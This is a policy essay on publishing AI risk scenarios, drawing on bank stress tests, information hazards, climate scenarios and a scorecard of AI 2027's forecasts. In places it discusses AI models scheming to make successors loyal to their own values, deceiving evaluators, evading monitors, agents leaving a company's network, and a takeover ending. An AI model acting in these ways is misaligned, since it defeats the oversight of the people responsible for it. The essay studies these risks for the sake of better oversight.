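For years, bank regulators have published stress tests, in which they describe a severe recession and calculate how much each bank would lose in it. The Federal Reserve's 2024 scenario had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by 36%. The Fed explains that such scenarios are not forecasts, and publishing this one caused no panic, even though its unemployment rate matched the low end of Amodei's forecast.

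The first big American test took place under much worse conditions, during the financial crisis. In May 2009, regulators published results for 19 large banks by name and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in extra capital. Investors could have fled the weak banks, but nine of the ten had raised enough by November. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino later found in an event study that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Share prices responded to the unexpected part of the shortfall, which suggests that the results gave investors useful information.

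Later stress tests also provide some evidence against the fear that investors will stop thinking for themselves. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner studied the results the Fed published up to 2015 and found unusually large price moves and heavy trading in the tested banks' shares. They found no sign that analysts did less research of their own.

Europe's July 2010 bank stress test shows the danger of a reassuring scenario. Only 7 of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. This gave investors good reason to distrust the next set of results.

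An AI company that publishes a scenario has fewer advantages than US bank regulators had in 2009. The regulators tested every bank against the same hypothetical recession, used confidential loan records, and did not own the banks they were judging. The US Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, so investors who read bad results already knew where the missing capital would come from.

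## How should a scenario be published, and what should be left out?

Even an accurate, well-meant scenario can help a terrorist, provoke a rival into moving faster, or end up in the text that AI models learn from. A company can avoid some of this harm by leaving things out. But if it leaves out too much, outsiders can't check the scenario and have to trust the company.

### Recipes, ideas and attention

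*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can give an attacker information he lacks. An idea alone can be enough for someone with the skill to work out the details. For example, people who know that an atomic bomb is possible are more likely to succeed in building one. Drawing attention to a known danger can also do harm. An attacker has many options, so experts who worry publicly about one of them make his search easier, even if they tell him nothing new.

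Public warnings can draw terrorists' attention to a weapon. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started work on anthrax, though as far as anyone knows it never produced a usable weapon.

A company can easily leave the instructions for an attack out of a scenario, but it can't describe the scenario without revealing the idea. This hardly matters for plagues and cyberattacks, because anyone who follows the news already knows that experts fear AI will help with both. It matters a lot if a company's staff think of an attack that nobody has described. They should first tell the people who can defend against it, as security researchers do when they report a software flaw privately and wait to publish it until the maker has had time to fix it,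 often 90 days. This works less well in biology, because people's immune systems can't be patched like software.

Keeping quiet also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to do the same. Soviet spies were also reporting the American work, so his letter may not have been decisive.

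### Can a warning start a race?

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States built one, and Germany never came close. Something similar may have happened in AI. Sam Altman feared superhuman AI, so he proposed that someone build it before Google did. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found a more careful company, and now both companies are racing.

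Bostrom describes how a country with a comfortable military lead can make itself less safe by inventing new weapons quickly. Its secrets leak, its enemies catch up, and both sides end up with more destructive weapons. By the same reasoning, an AI company that reports how much its models speed up research gives its rivals a reason to speed up research with their own models.

This is a better argument for withholding methods than for withholding warnings. Rivals can already see what Claude does by paying for it, and they hardly need an essay to learn that AI might speed up AI research. They would gain much more from knowing how Anthropic organises the work. To decide whether to slow research down, governments need to know how fast it is going, but they don't need to know the methods.

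### Do stories about misbehaving AI make AI misbehave?

Language models learn from text that includes a great deal about AI systems that lie, scheme and seize power. A model that has learned that AI assistants behave this way might do the same when told that it is an AI assistant. A company that publishes warnings about such behavior could therefore help to cause it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this worry in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and varied only the text about AI in each version's training data. They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. One question, based on *AI 2027*, asked whether the model would secretly make its successor loyal to the model's own values.

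For two versions, the researchers added millions of artificial documents about situations like those in some of the questions. They held back the other questions to see whether any effect would spread to them.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, questions the documents covered | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
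| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for the worry, because models that read less about AI gave better answers to both sets of questions. The third row is weaker evidence. The documents about misbehaving AI raised misaligned answers by only six points on the questions they covered, and not at all on the others. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so 51% may mean the model had no preference.

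Developers train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. This result offers limited reassurance because Tice and colleagues found that some other ways of adding the documents, such as late in training, did lasting harm. They also used models far smaller than commercial ones, trained each version only once, and tested the models by having them pick between two answers, which is very different from running a company's computers.

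Company essays probably supply less training text than the study's documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1% of the total, or 5.5 billion tokens. Amodei's 20,000-word essay is roughly 27,000 tokens, so it would take about 200,000 essays of that length to match them. Journalists and bloggers repeat a famous warning many times, but probably not that many. The text that the researchers removed also included science fiction about evil machines, so we can't tell from the second row how much harm company warnings do.

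A developer can also remove its own scenarios from its training data, but it can't make its rivals remove them from theirs. The study suggests that adding good examples is a better remedy. This helped far more than removing bad ones, though it lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. In many of the good examples, an AI system considers doing something harmful and decides against it. A developer could add such an ending to its scenario, which would also show human readers what good behaviour looks like.

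### Who should see the details?

A company can publish a scenario in layers, with the outline for everyone and the sensitive details for officials or vetted experts. For an engineered plague, it could publish the information hospitals need to prepare, a description of the kind of attacker it has in mind, and its estimate of how likely such an attack is. Vetted experts could also see how much the company's models help at each stage of making the plague.

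Virologists faced the question of what to leave out in 2011, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended publishing the results without the methods, and the government planned to give the methods to researchers who needed them. But officials never set up a workable system for sharing them. In 2012 the board read revised papers and supported publication, and journals printed both in full. AI companies can share withheld details more easily, because they already send confidential reports to regulators.

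The drawback of layers became clear in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

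Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He may be right, since rivals would copy whatever had worked. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

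METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". The article also describes research that OpenAI published soon afterwards, which had richer data and a much more modest result, with OpenAI's progress speeding up only slightly on a similar measure. This suggests that Anthropic could have released more, although OpenAI may have had less to hide.

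Publishing in layers can also mislead people when the public version gives a different impression from the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

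The public sentence may well have been accurate, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe either 1.2 or 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public learned this only because METR had read both versions and could discuss how they differed.

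A company that publishes in layers should therefore let at least one outsider read everything and announce whether the public version gives a fair picture. METR already has the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. This arrangement can work well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR could tell readers that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

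Companies could also set a date for lifting their redactions. At the present pace, other developers will probably work out by the end of 2027 how Anthropic sped up its research in 2026. Anthropic could then publish the evidence without telling them much new, and everyone could check whether METR had judged it well.

### What makes a scenario dependable?

Readers can rely on a scenario more if they can examine each part of it. Anthropic's economists published their formulas, so anyone can slow the supply of capital in their model and see the wage gains disappear. A scenario without equations can still list its steps, the evidence for each one, and what would happen if that step failed.

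Listing the steps also guards against the common mistake of thinking a story is more likely because it is more detailed. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. A scenario also becomes less likely with each uncertain step it adds. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance (0.8^5).

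A company that publishes a gripping scenario should also say how likely it thinks the scenario is, or give a good reason for not doing so. One good reason is that the scenario is meant only to test whether people could cope, like the recession in a bank stress test. But a scenario meant to persuade lawmakers to slow down AI should come with an estimate of its likelihood.

The company should also name early signs that would show which scenario is unfolding. A good sign appears while there is still time to act, differs clearly between scenarios, and is something people already measure. Unemployment is a poor sign for Anthropic's economic scenarios because it barely differs between them before 2028. For a loss of control, the share of tests in which each new model evades its monitors would be a much better sign.

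Outside reviewers can catch errors in all of this, but only if the company lets them disagree in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. METR published its original review beside an updated one and explained what had changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Criticism like this deserves more weight than praise, because a reviewer who needs the company's permission to do another review has a reason to be polite.

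### How *AI 2027* has scored so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which was written outside the AI companies, is the best example of people checking their own scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They wrote two endings, one in which developers race and one in which they slow down, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

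In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later added that, with data up to July, the figure looked more like 75%.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
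| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Other forecasters also missed on the coding test. In a survey that Epoch AI later analysed with the scenario's authors, forecasters expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%.

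The overall grade depends on how one averages. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. But 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first. They deserve credit for choosing this sensible method even though it gave their scenario a lower grade. They also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

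The grade helps readers adjust the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, these events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would come after 28 to 44 months, between August 2027 and December 2028. Both ranges assume a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved their own range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

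Several of their predictions for 2026 are already close to what has happened. In its list of things to watch, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, noted that the scenario had the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at $67.8 billion in the third quarter, and investors valued it at about $2 trillion when it listed. The scenario also had AI speeding up AI software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is similar, although METR measured how fast the models were improving, which is slightly different.

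The forecasters have kept revising their dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained why Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) again gave slightly earlier dates and described "huge weaknesses" in the forecasters' original method. After METR's November report, Kokotajlo wrote that runaway progress seemed likely in 2027 after all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks many people who changed their minds that month should have done so long before, since the companies had already been reporting how fast they were going. The complaint is fair, but readers can make it only because the forecasters publish their dates and reasons.

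The grades measure the speed of the story but are little help in judging its danger. In the worse ending, AI systems deceive their makers and eventually take over. A company's revenue is almost no evidence of whether that will happen, so the scenario could score 100% for 2026 and still be wrong about the part that matters most. Future scenarios should include checkable predictions about misbehaviour, such as how often models will try to deceive their evaluators in a given year.

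The title of AI 2027 also caused trouble. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A company that puts a year in a headline should print its odds for that year beside it.

### Who should write scenarios?

No author has both full knowledge and full independence.

| Author | What they can know | Whom they depend on | Main weakness |
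|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Unreleased models, internal incidents | Investors and customers | Chooses what to leave out |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of what staff know | The company, for access | Can lose their access |
| Independent groups | Public data, former employees' experience | Donors | Must guess what happens inside |
| Public bodies | Published research, sometimes confidential reports | Governments | Slow |

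Embedded evaluators work in a company's offices with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the inspectors who visit nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. So far their visits have been short. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

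Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information for narrowly defined reasons, but the evaluators would control the text. METR's November report fell well short of this because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public.

Evaluators can also grow too close to the company. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies but does accept free use of their models. During work on the November report, Anthropic offered a job to one co-author, who declined it. Under METR's new rules, anyone in that position would have to withdraw. This is a good rule, but AI companies, unlike banks, can mostly still refuse to let examiners in.

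Independent groups have more freedom. Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't need to ask a lawyer before describing a company losing control of its models, and they have no shares to protect. But they had to invent a company and guess at its internal progress, and they overestimated its lead over its rivals.

The best-known public body in this field produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023, and about 100 experts, backed by some 30 countries, contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. The report summarises the evidence and the disagreements among experts but doesn't recommend policies, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing. It is also slow. In an article listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Bengio and two colleagues explain that they had to publish an early update because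 AI was advancing too fast for an annual report.

It would make sense for a company to write the first steps of a scenario, for embedded evaluators to check them against the company's records, and for independent groups and public bodies to write the later steps, in which banks, hospitals and governments respond.

### What climate scenarios can teach

A public body could also set assumptions for every company to use. In 2017 an international task force recommended that companies explain how their business would cope with different amounts of climate change. Companies could choose their own scenarios, so investors found the answers hard to compare. Since 2020 a network of central banks and financial regulators has published shared scenarios, which range from an early and orderly move away from fossil fuels to a "hot house world" in which governments do little more than they already do. The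 Bank of England built on them in 2021, when it asked large banks and insurers to estimate their losses in the same three scenarios, so that none could report smaller losses by choosing a milder one.

AI companies could all answer the same set of questions in the same format. Suppose they all had to assume that the pace of AI research doubles again within a year. Each could then report which of its safeguards would still work, how quickly it would notice a swarm of agents leaving its network, and what it would do next. Readers could compare Anthropic's answers with Meta's, which they can't do when one company writes essays and the other writes almost nothing.

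Critics of the climate scenarios have found problems that AI scenarios would probably share. In 2023 British actuaries and climate scientists complained in *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* that many financial models left out tipping points, migration and conflict. These omissions made the hot house world scenario look surprisingly mild, and some pension funds reported that it would hardly affect them. Anthropic's economic model leaves out recessions and financial crashes, so it could reassure people in the same way.

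When everyone uses the same assumptions, an error in them affects everyone's results. In 2024 the central banks' network based its estimates of climate damage on a new study in *Nature*. Other economists then found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had a large effect on the results, and the journal retracted the study in December 2025.

People also tend to forget that a scenario isn't a forecast. To study very high emissions, climate scientists long used a pathway called RCP8.5, in which the world burns about five times as much coal by 2100. Its creators didn't say how likely it was, so readers made their own assumptions, and many papers described it as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters reminded their colleagues that it was an unlikely worst case.

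Shared scenarios for AI should therefore come with odds and be revised more than once a year. Companies should also keep publishing their own, because the shared scenarios may leave out a danger that only one company has seen.
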